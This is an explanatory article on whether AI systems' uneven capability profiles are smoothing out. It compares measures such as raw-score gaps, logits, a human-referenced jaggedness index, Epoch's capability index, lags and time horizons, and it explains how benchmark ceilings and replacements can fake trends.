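# Are AI capability profiles converging or becoming more jagged?

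## What is a jagged capability profile?

A capability profile is an AI system's level of performance in each of several domains, such as mathematics, programming or reading images. Researchers call a profile jagged when the system's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. Today's AI systems have jagged profiles, and people in the field disagree about whether further progress will even them out.

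In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest for the world's best high-school students. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, compares that result with ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks. As of spring 2026, the best model on ClockBench gave the correct time in 50.6% of cases, compared with 90.1% for people. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the contrast describes the field as a whole rather than a single system.

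### Where the term comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, long before it was called jaggedness. He observed that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old are very hard to reproduce. A common explanation of this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. The gap persists. According to Stanford HAI, robots now succeed at 89.4% of tasks in RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but at only 12% of real household tasks.

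Language models also have uneven abilities. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, handled complex language tasks well after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) about an experiment on management consultants. The peer-reviewed version (2026), which has the same title, describes the design in full. The experiment randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, or with GPT-4 plus a short course on how to prompt it.

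About half of the consultants (385) did 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do tasks like these. On a ten-point scale, graders gave the unaided consultants an average of 4.38, those with GPT-4 5.68, and those who also had the course 5.86. The consultants with AI finished more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

The other 373 had to say which of a company's brands had the most room to grow. A spreadsheet suggested the wrong answer, and they could find the right one only by reading interview notes carefully. Without AI, 84% answered correctly, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the course. Graders who did not know the correct answer nevertheless rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent.

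So AI can help a consultant with one task and harm their work on another that looks about equally hard to them. But the experiment is a poor guide to how uneven GPT-4's abilities were. It included only one task where GPT-4 made the work worse, and the researchers had designed that task so that GPT-4 would struggle. It also scored the consultant and GPT-4 together rather than GPT-4 alone.

"Jagged intelligence" followed in July 2024, from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. The examples in Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* (2024) include leading models that called 9.11 bigger than 9.9 and a version of ChatGPT that counted only two r's in "barrier". The Indian Express and other press outlets credit him with coining the term. O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives a fuller account. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study,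 replied to Karpathy within three minutes and pointed to the earlier paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

### Benchmarks, frontiers and training

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of what anyone knows about capability profiles comes from benchmarks.

"Frontier" has two meanings. In the consultant study, it meant the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does not. People who track progress usually mean the best performance that any AI system has reached by a given date. A frontier profile in this second sense combines results from different systems, including a Google system's olympiad score and an OpenAI model's clock score, so it can look smoother than the profile of any single model on the market.

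A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

Two training methods do much to shape a model's profile. In pretraining, a model acquires a broad range of abilities by learning to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, articles and computer code. In reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says this method needs tasks that a model can start afresh each time, attempt very many times, and have scored without a human. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions better than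 business strategy does, and Karpathy thinks this difference is why the frontier is jagged.

### Levels, rates and correlations

"Are capability profiles converging?" is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

The level of jaggedness is how far apart a model's abilities in different domains are at one moment. Morris and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, it scored 13.20, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5. That put it (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which put it 1.02 standard deviations below. The gap between the two domains was about three human standard deviations.

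Rates concern how fast each domain moves. The same calculation for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, gives this:

| Score in human standard deviations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | +1.99 | +2.29 | +0.30 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | −1.02 | +0.47 | +1.49 |
| Gap between them | 3.01 | 1.82 | −1.19 |

Visual reasoning started behind mathematics and improved about five times as fast, so the profile became smoother. Morris and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate a method, and the numbers are weak evidence of convergence. AIME has only 15 questions, so no successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained more than 0.51 standard deviations on it, however good it was at mathematics. The mathematics scores were also measured relative to human experts. They would be higher relative to ordinary adults, and the gap between mathematics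 and visual reasoning would be wider.

Clock reading is another skill with a low level and a high rate. When ClockBench came out in 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%, as the news site The Decoder reported. The 50.6% of spring 2026 was still far below human performance, but it was nearly four times the earlier score. (The human figure moved by a point between the two reports, so the test may not have been quite identical.)

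A model can improve in every domain without its capabilities converging. Suppose its score rises from 40% to 80% in mathematics and from 10% to 25% in event planning. The gap between the two has grown from 30 points to 55, which someone who follows each domain separately would miss. However, the ratio of the mathematics score to the planning score has fallen from 4 to 3.2, so whether the two domains have moved closer together depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio.

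A correlation between two domains measures whether, across many models, those that are better at one are also better at the other. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in clock reading. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every model scores 50 points lower in clock reading than in mathematics. Now suppose they score 70, 60 and 50 in mathematics and 50, 60 and 70 in clock reading. The two domains have the same average, but the correlation is -1.

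Real models show hints of both patterns. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by 1,503 points to 1,481 in the Arena ranking, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Halfbuilt (2026) reports the reverse order on the clock test, where GPT-5.4 scored about 50% and Anthropic's Claude scored 8.9%. One reversed pair is too little evidence to establish a correlation, which requires scores from many models. But it does show why the question is worth asking about AI, even though it would seem odd to ask it about people. Karpathy, quoted in The Indian Express, contrasts AI with the human brain, where abilities are "all highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood.

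### Where to look for unevenness

Most of the examples so far compare different domains, but capabilities can also be uneven within one. A model with a high average in mathematics can solve contest problems and still call 9.11 larger than 9.9. Chatbots can also fail at simple everyday reasoning. When Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several of them whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away, they recommended walking. A benchmark average hides failures like these because a few misses barely change it.

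Jaggedness within a model is separate from differences between developers' models, but the word "converging" can confuse the two. Stanford HAI describes top model performance as "converging" because four companies were within 25 points of one another in the Arena ranking in March 2026. Here the word refers to the companies' overall scores, so all four could still have equally jagged models, with weaknesses in the same areas or in different ones.

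Occupations are the fourth place to look for jaggedness, and for many readers the most important. A job consists of many tasks, so a model can be excellent at most of them and still be unable to do the job. In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, a researcher at a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a colleague who manages the centre's finances. The work requires knowing how to use several awkward university portals, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to ask for an exception, but it doesn't require rare intellectual ability.

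### Why people are the reference point

Raw scores on two benchmarks are not enough to show which of a model's abilities is stronger. If a model gets 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second test may just have harder questions. Comparing the abilities requires an outside measure of difficulty, and for jaggedness that measure is how hard people find each test.

Morris and colleagues call a capability profile smooth if it rises and dips where the human profile does, and jagged only to the extent that it departs from that pattern. Most adults are far better at reading clocks than at olympiad mathematics, so a model that is uneven in the same way would count as smooth. So would a model that is worse than people by the same margin at everything, or better by the same margin. Because no individual is equally good at everything, Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people.

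The consultant study used a slightly different human reference, which was how hard a task seems to the people who do it. Perceived and measured difficulty usually go together, but a task can look routine even though most people who try it fail, as might have happened with the brand question in a less able group.

A low score alone does not show that a model's capability profile is jagged. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), in a table dated 17 September 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as resolving 28.0% of a set of 30 Android programming tasks. That could be a dip in the model's profile, or most professional programmers could also fail these tasks, and we can't tell which without human scores on the same 30 tasks.

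Morris and colleagues acknowledge that when humans are the reference, categories drawn from human psychology can miss skills that models have and people lack.

### What it means for untested abilities

Nobody can test a model on everything. We can infer a lot about a person's abilities from a few test results, and we assume that an olympiad medallist can tell the time. If models' abilities were correlated in the same way, a handful of benchmarks would predict the rest, and a single trend line could represent overall progress. Toner's example of such a line is a well-known chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler and then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. She guesses that important weaknesses will persist for some time, though she considers this compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the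 long run. If she is right, the order in which abilities arrive matters a lot, and a general trend line will not show it.

The three quantities affect prediction differently. Predicting one score from another is difficult when the gap between them changes unpredictably from one model to the next, and then there is little substitute for testing each ability directly. A wide gap in levels does not by itself make prediction hard. If clock reading always trailed mathematics by 50 points, a mathematics score would be enough to work out the clock score.

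## How can unevenness be measured across unlike benchmarks?

A model that scores 80% on a mathematics test and 80% on a test of event planning may not be equally good at both, since one test may be harder. Researchers need a common unit to compare domains. They have proposed several, and the choice of unit can determine whether the same gap appears to be growing or shrinking.

### Points and logits

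Suppose a model scores 90% in domain A and 50% in domain B, and its successor scores 99% and 80%. The gap has fallen from 40 percentage points to 19, so the profile looks smoother.

Comparing the mistakes suggests the opposite. The model's mistakes per 100 questions fell from 10 to 1 in A and from 50 to 20 in B. It used to make five times as many mistakes in B as in A, and it now makes twenty times as many.

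The logit scale captures this second view. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log of the odds of success. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, score | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Successor, score | 99% | 80% | 19 points |
| First model, logits | 2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Successor, logits | 4.60 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

Points are a reasonable choice for someone who checks every answer and wants to know how many will be usable. Someone who lets the model work unsupervised cares more about the rate of mistakes, which logits track better. But near the top of a test, a small change in score shifts the logits a lot. If the successor had scored 97% in A instead of 99%, the gap would have been 2.09 logits, slightly smaller than at the start. Whether the profile became more jagged therefore depends on two questions in a hundred,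 and on a nearly saturated benchmark two questions may be faulty.

Neither scale solves the original problem, because easier questions in B would shrink the gap on both scales. A fair comparison needs a reference point outside the two tests, and the main options are people and other AI models.

### Measuring against people

Morris and colleagues use people. Their jaggedness index begins by converting each of a model's scores into human standard deviations from the human average, as in the Gemini example above, and then limits extreme values:

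z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation, and C is a cap, for example 3. Without the cap, one skill far above human level could outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues admit that a cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile corresponds to 2.3 standard deviations and the 99.9th to 3.1.

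The index, J, is the standard deviation of these capped scores across the N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ(z′ − z̄′)² )

where z̄′ is the model's average capped score. A model that differs from people by the same margin at every task has a J of 0. Strengths and weaknesses do not cancel out, because squaring makes every departure from the average positive. The change between generations is ΔJ, the new model's J minus the old one's. A negative ΔJ means a smoother profile.

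Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of +1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning average 0.49. Each is about 1.50 from that average, so J = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's scores of +2.29 and +0.47 average 1.38, and J = 0.91. ΔJ is about −0.60.

With two tasks, J is always half the gap between them, so it adds no information. A third task could reverse the result. If both Gemini models were two standard deviations below people at reading clocks, J would be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, making the newer model slightly more jagged. Two models also give only one change, which is too few to show a trend, however many tasks are included. Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to future research.

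The choice of tasks therefore matters a great deal, and they discuss three ways to make it. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short, since leading theories of human intelligence have about ten to twenty broad categories. But it is unclear how well those categories predict performance on practical work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be enormous; one European list has about 14,000 entries. The third option is to follow what people use AI for, but usage changes with the economy and reveals a shift only after it has happened.

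Measuring in human standard deviations can also hide unevenness, because one standard deviation is a small difference on tests where people score alike and a large one where their scores vary. Suppose people average 98% on an easy test, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 60% on a hard one, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that scores 95% on the easy test and 0% on the hard one is three standard deviations below the human average on both, so its J is 0 even though it is nearly perfect on one test and fails the other completely.

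J also depends on who is in the reference group. Suppose the mathematics scores in the Gemini example were relative to ordinary adults instead of experts, and those adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 2. These figures are invented, but not absurd for an olympiad qualifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 6.1 standard deviations above them and, with a cap of 3, its J would be 2.01 instead of 1.50. Morris and colleagues think that data on average adults are easier to find, but that experts may be more informative about practical skills. Either choice can be defended, but mixing them, as the Gemini example does, makes J hard to interpret.

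Good data on human performance are scarce. Collecting them requires recruiting people, giving them the same questions as the model under similar conditions, and reporting both the average and the spread of their scores. Many benchmarks come with a single human average or none. Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with a five-task profile in which only two of the bars come from real scores.

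### Measuring against other models

Other models are a much easier reference group to use, because developers and researchers test them all the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses models' benchmark results to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model's general capability. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

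The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing specialists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Suppose Ann outscores Ben on an algebra exam, and Ben outscores Cara on a geometry exam. Ann and Cara never took the same exam, but Ben's results suggest that Ann is stronger than Cara. And if Ben scored 80% in algebra but 40% in geometry, the geometry exam was probably harder. That conclusion assumes that Ben is equally good at both subjects, and the ECI relies on a similar assumption about AI models.

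Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation that connects a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (not the cap in the jaggedness index), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly the score rises as models improve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Differences in benchmark slopes alone can make a profile look uneven. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, have the same difficulty on Epoch's ECI scale, 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI goes from 14 points behind WeirdML to 13 points ahead, though only general capability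 has changed. Converting the scores to logits does not remove the effect, since ARC-AGI gains 2.1 logits and WeirdML gains 0.8.

Using the equation requires estimating every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, which is why the overlaps matter so much. They chose the estimates that minimized the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores.

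Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but that doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, because the zero point is arbitrary.

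Epoch has since replaced the single best fit with a Bayesian one, which uses the same equation but produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch publishes the average of each model's plausible capability values and a 90% interval. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark separates models best. The two anchors have no interval because they define the scale, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

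These intervals do not cover the possibility that one number is a poor summary. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully capture a model's capabilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

### The index for a single domain

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which give a rough capability profile for each model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch holds the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index fixed, then re-estimates each model's capability from its scores on at least two benchmarks in one domain.

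If ARC-AGI were the only benchmark, a model that scored 80% on it would have a capability of about 152 (145.4 + 1.39/0.21). With several benchmarks, Epoch picks the capability that best fits all the scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again 130 and GPT-5 again 150. For cybersecurity, Epoch first adds 34 tests to the general index, which contains almost none, and fits everything again.

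A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, lists the September 2026 scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Astra is therefore stronger in mathematics than in software engineering, relative to other models with its general score.

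These indices cannot show which domain has progressed faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 in every domain, so every domain seems to have gained 20 points between them. If models had improved enormously in mathematics and barely at all in software engineering, both indices would still show a 20-point gain. For this reason, Epoch AI tells readers not to compare long-term trends between domains. The indices can still reveal a sudden jump, or a model family that moves from below its general level to above it in one domain.

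### Weaknesses that every model shares

A more basic limitation of comparing models with one another is that it can hide a weakness they all share. Suppose every model with an ECI of 150 scores about 12% on a clock-reading test. The calculation will then treat the test as hard. With a slope of 0.1, a difficulty of 170 predicts a score of 12%, so a clock-reading index would give these models 150, the same as their general score, and clock reading would not look like a weakness. But a person who read 90% of the clocks correctly would score 192 on the same scale, 42 points above the models.

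J would register the gap because it compares models with people. This is its main difference from a model-referenced measure such as a domain-specific ECI, which shows where one model is unusual among models but misses a weakness they all share. Human-referenced measures such as J can detect a shared weakness, but only where human scores exist, and the measured size of the weakness depends on whose scores are used. One compromise is to add groups of people to the calculation as extra test-takers, which also requires human scores on many benchmarks.

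The ADeLe Team, whose members have developed a competing way of evaluating AI, makes a related point about factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying abilities that explain the differences between test-takers (principal component analysis works in a similar way). If most models of a generation lack an ability, it explains none of the differences between them, and factor analysis will not detect it. The team also considers it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged, but both can be true. If all models are equally bad at tasks involving clocks, a single number might still describe how they differ from one another, even though each is jagged compared with people.

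The team's own method, ADeLe, tries to avoid using a reference group. Experts define 18 abilities in advance, such as attention and kinds of knowledge, and write a scale for each one that rates how much of it a question demands. A model's profile shows how its success rate falls as the demand for each ability rises. New models do not shift these scales, whereas Epoch AI says a model's ECI may change slightly as other models' results are added. However, a demand of 4 for attention is comparable with a demand of 4 for knowledge only if the experts calibrated the two scales to match. The team first released ADeLe in early 2025 and acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since.

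### Months and hours

Another possible common unit is time, measured as the number of months one domain lags behind another. Epoch AI already measures such lags between groups of models. It reports that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. The same method could compare domains if both have the same kind of bar, such as the average adult's score. For example, if the best models reached that bar in mathematics in January 2024 and in visual reasoning in January 2026, visual reasoning would lag by 24 months.

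A constant lag between two domains can look like divergence or convergence in raw scores. Suppose the best score in domain A, measured every two years, is 2%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 98%, and domain B follows the same path two years later. From the second measurement on, the gap in percentage points is 8, 40, 40 and 8. Someone who compared only the last two measurements would report rapid convergence, although B is still two years behind.

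However, the lag is unknown until the slower domain reaches the bar, and the domains of most interest often haven't. A shortcut is to divide the current gap by the annual rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. That gap equals about four months of progress. But the shortcut assumes that progress continues at the same rate and that the units mean the same thing throughout the scale.

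Time horizons use the working time of skilled people instead of calendar time. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours in programming and 15 minutes in bookkeeping has a sixteenfold gap, or four doublings. The unit is easy to understand and is the same in every domain. But someone has to time people doing the tasks, and time horizons don't suit some abilities. Reading a clock takes people a few seconds whether the clock is easy or difficult for a model, so we would learn very little from a time horizon for clock reading.

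Time horizons and the ECI are closely related. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI was launched.

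A steady rise in the ECI therefore goes with an exponential rise in time horizons, so a gap between domains can widen in hours while staying constant as a ratio. Suppose the time horizon in one domain is always a quarter of that in another. When the leading domain goes from four hours to 16, the lagging one goes from one hour to four. The ratio is unchanged, but the difference grows from three hours to 12.

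### Does any scale have equal steps?

These disagreements raise the question of whether one scale is correct. In his August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that we have no scale of AI capability with equal intervals, meaning one where a step is the same amount everywhere. Temperature has such a scale. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, so we can say that one day warmed up twice as much as another. Lewis thinks we can't currently make comparisons like this for AI capability.

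Lewis argues that the distances between models' ECI scores come from the equation. Benchmark results show that one model scored 73% and another 88%, but the S-shaped curve determines how far apart their capabilities are. On the standard curve, the step from 50% to 73% is the same size as the step from 73% to 88%. A different curve would give different steps, and the data barely favour one over another. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. He accepts that changing the curve would alter the details more than the overall picture. But the ECI also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, and without that assumption it could only rank the models.

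His second objection would apply even if the steps were real. Equal steps in the ability to answer benchmark questions may not be equal steps in the ability those questions are meant to test. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to call them 50% better.

Lewis argues that treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. They seem safer because hours have a true zero and four hours is twice two. But METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that 426-minute gain would mean one routine upgrade was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

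Epoch AI, by contrast, calls its index's scale linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. But many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases in between made GPT-5 less of a surprise, or that the estimates for the older models rest on too few scores to be reliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the steps are largely a product of the method, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. No independent measure of capability exists that could settle the matter.

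If Lewis is right, many statements about convergence are doubtful, including "the gap has halved" and "this domain is improving twice as fast". Rank orders still hold, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change which of two models is ahead. The dates when models cross a fixed threshold also hold. If the best model first matched the average adult at a task in March, that is true whether we plot the scores in points or in logits.

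Some claims about gaps also hold up, provided that both domains are on a scale whose order we trust. If the leading domain doesn't change and the lagging one improves without overtaking it, the gap has shrunk however the scale is spaced. If both improve, whether the gap has shrunk can depend on the spacing. In the example at the start of this section, A and B both improved, and measuring in points and in logits led to opposite conclusions. Both of Gemini's abilities improved too, so even the fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 depends on assuming that a human standard deviation represents the same difference in ability at the top of the range as in the middle.

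I don't think all scales are equally good. A scale would need very strange spacing to make Gemini's large gain in visual reasoning a smaller step than its slight gain in mathematics. Convergence that appears in points, logits and months is much more credible than convergence that appears in only one of them.

| Measure | Unit | Reference group | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in raw scores | Percentage points | None | Differences in how hard the tests are; progress near 100% looks small |
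| Gap in logits | Log-odds of success | None | Differences in difficulty and slope; a few faulty questions near 100% can change the result |
| Jaggedness index (J) | Human standard deviations | Average adults or experts | Domains without human scores; differences beyond the cap |
| General ECI | Points, with two models fixed at 130 and 150 | Other AI models | Unevenness between domains |
| Domain-specific ECI | Points on a scale with the same anchors | Other AI models | Weaknesses that all models share; differences in long-term progress between domains |
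| ADeLe profile | Level of demand | None; experts define the levels | Abilities outside the 18; mismatches between the experts' scales |
| Lag | Months | Depends on the bar, such as the average adult | Domains that have not reached the bar |
| Time horizon by domain | Skilled-human working time | The people who did the timed tasks | Abilities where harder tasks do not take people longer |

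## Can benchmark ceilings and replacements fake a trend?

Benchmark scores can only range from 0% to 100%, so the gap between two domains can seem to grow and then shrink even when nothing about the domains has changed.

Suppose the expected score on each of two benchmarks follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). One benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and the other 2. Three successive models have abilities of −2, 1 and 4.

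| | Ability −2 | Ability 1 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier benchmark | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| Harder benchmark | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| Gap in points | 10 | 46 | 10 |
| Gap in logits | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second benchmark was always two units harder than the other. The first model is too weak for either test and the last is nearly good enough to get full marks on both, so the scores are far apart only for the models in between. Someone who had only the scores would wrongly report that the two domains diverged and then converged.

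Logits give the right answer here because both curves have the same slope and run from 0% to 100%, which is often not true of real benchmarks.

A similar rise and fall appears in Epoch AI's published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
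|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 85% | 85% |
| FrontierMath | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Gap in points | 48 | 75 | 60 |
| Gap in logits | at least 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Science pulled away from mathematics in percentage points until mid-2025, when mathematics began to catch up, but in logits mathematics was catching up the whole time. The early divergence in points is a floor effect, because GPT-4o could not score below zero on FrontierMath, however far the problems were beyond its ability. Its 0% is rounded from a score below 0.5%, so the table gives only a minimum.

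Scores near the limits are also imprecise measures of ability. The blog post *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates this imprecision using the ECI's curve for FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, plus or minus 4. The curve is flatter at 95%, so the same noise in the score corresponds to a much wider range of abilities. By the same calculation, the uncertainty at 98% is nearly 10 points, or half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The post describes this as a toy model and notes that real scores vary less near the extremes than the model assumes, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller.

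A test can also fail to register progress in the middle of its difficulty range. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 50 of difficulty 0 and 50 of difficulty 6. A model that improves from an ability of 2 to 4 gains only 10 points, because it could already answer most of the easy questions and still can't answer most of the hard ones. On a test with 100 questions of difficulty 3, the same improvement adds 46 points. A domain measured with the second test would seem to be advancing more than four times as fast as one measured with the first.

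In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 25 popular benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty from models' results, then measured how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. In 10 of the 25, that distance was at least a tenth of the full range of difficulty. They also proved that a benchmark can miss an improvement entirely if the improvement falls within the widest gap in difficulty between questions, and running the test more times doesn't help. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread isn't always the right target. Still, two domains with differently spaced questions will show different rates of progress even if models improve equally in both.

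### The cap in the jaggedness index

The jaggedness index, J, is also subject to a ceiling because it caps each score, for example at 3 human standard deviations from the average. Once a model exceeds the cap on every task, its capped scores are all equal and J is zero. A model that scores 4 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 40 above it on another would then count as perfectly smooth.

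The cap can make J rise and then fall, just as raw scores can. Suppose models' ability in one domain is always 4 standard deviations higher than in another, and both rise by 2 with each generation. The stronger domain goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and the weaker one −4, −2, 0, 2, 4. Without a cap, J is 2 in every generation. With values capped at ±3, J goes 1.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.

Removing the cap could make J infinite if the index included a task that no human can do. Morris and colleagues mention an alternative based on medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values, but it would not remove the ceilings of the tests themselves. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME 2025 and 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1, so any model with perfect scores on both has a J of 0.47, whatever its real abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a J of 1.50, so J was bound to fall eventually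 if its successors kept improving on both tests.

### Why new benchmarks reopen the gap

Ceilings tend to make profiles look smoother as models improve. But when a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with one that models score poorly on, which tends to make profiles look more jagged. Suppose a model scores 90% in each of three domains, and researchers replace one of the tests with a new one on which it scores 5%. The spread between domains rises from 0 to 85 points, even though the model hasn't changed.

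Some benchmarks deliberately select for models' weaknesses. According to Epoch AI, SimpleBench, a test of common-sense reasoning, consists of problems that are difficult for current models but easy for people. Its designers were looking for low scores at launch, so those scores are weak evidence of how common such weaknesses are.

Choosing questions because a model fails them can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher builds a "hard" test from the 300 or so that it gets wrong. The model starts at 0% on that test, but it should score about 70% on a second attempt without having improved. Real failures are much less random, so the effect is smaller in practice, but questions that one model misses by chance will usually be easier for the next.

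ARC-AGI shows how quickly a gap can reopen. The harder ARC-AGI-2 replaced the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, followed in March 2026. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. That was the highest ARC-AGI-3 score in the first version of the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but a revision in April put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

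The new gap didn't last long. ARC Prize measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, it also scored Astra at 99.9% using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. That harness had memory features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, so a chart that ended at 99.9% would mix progress in the model with a change of harness.

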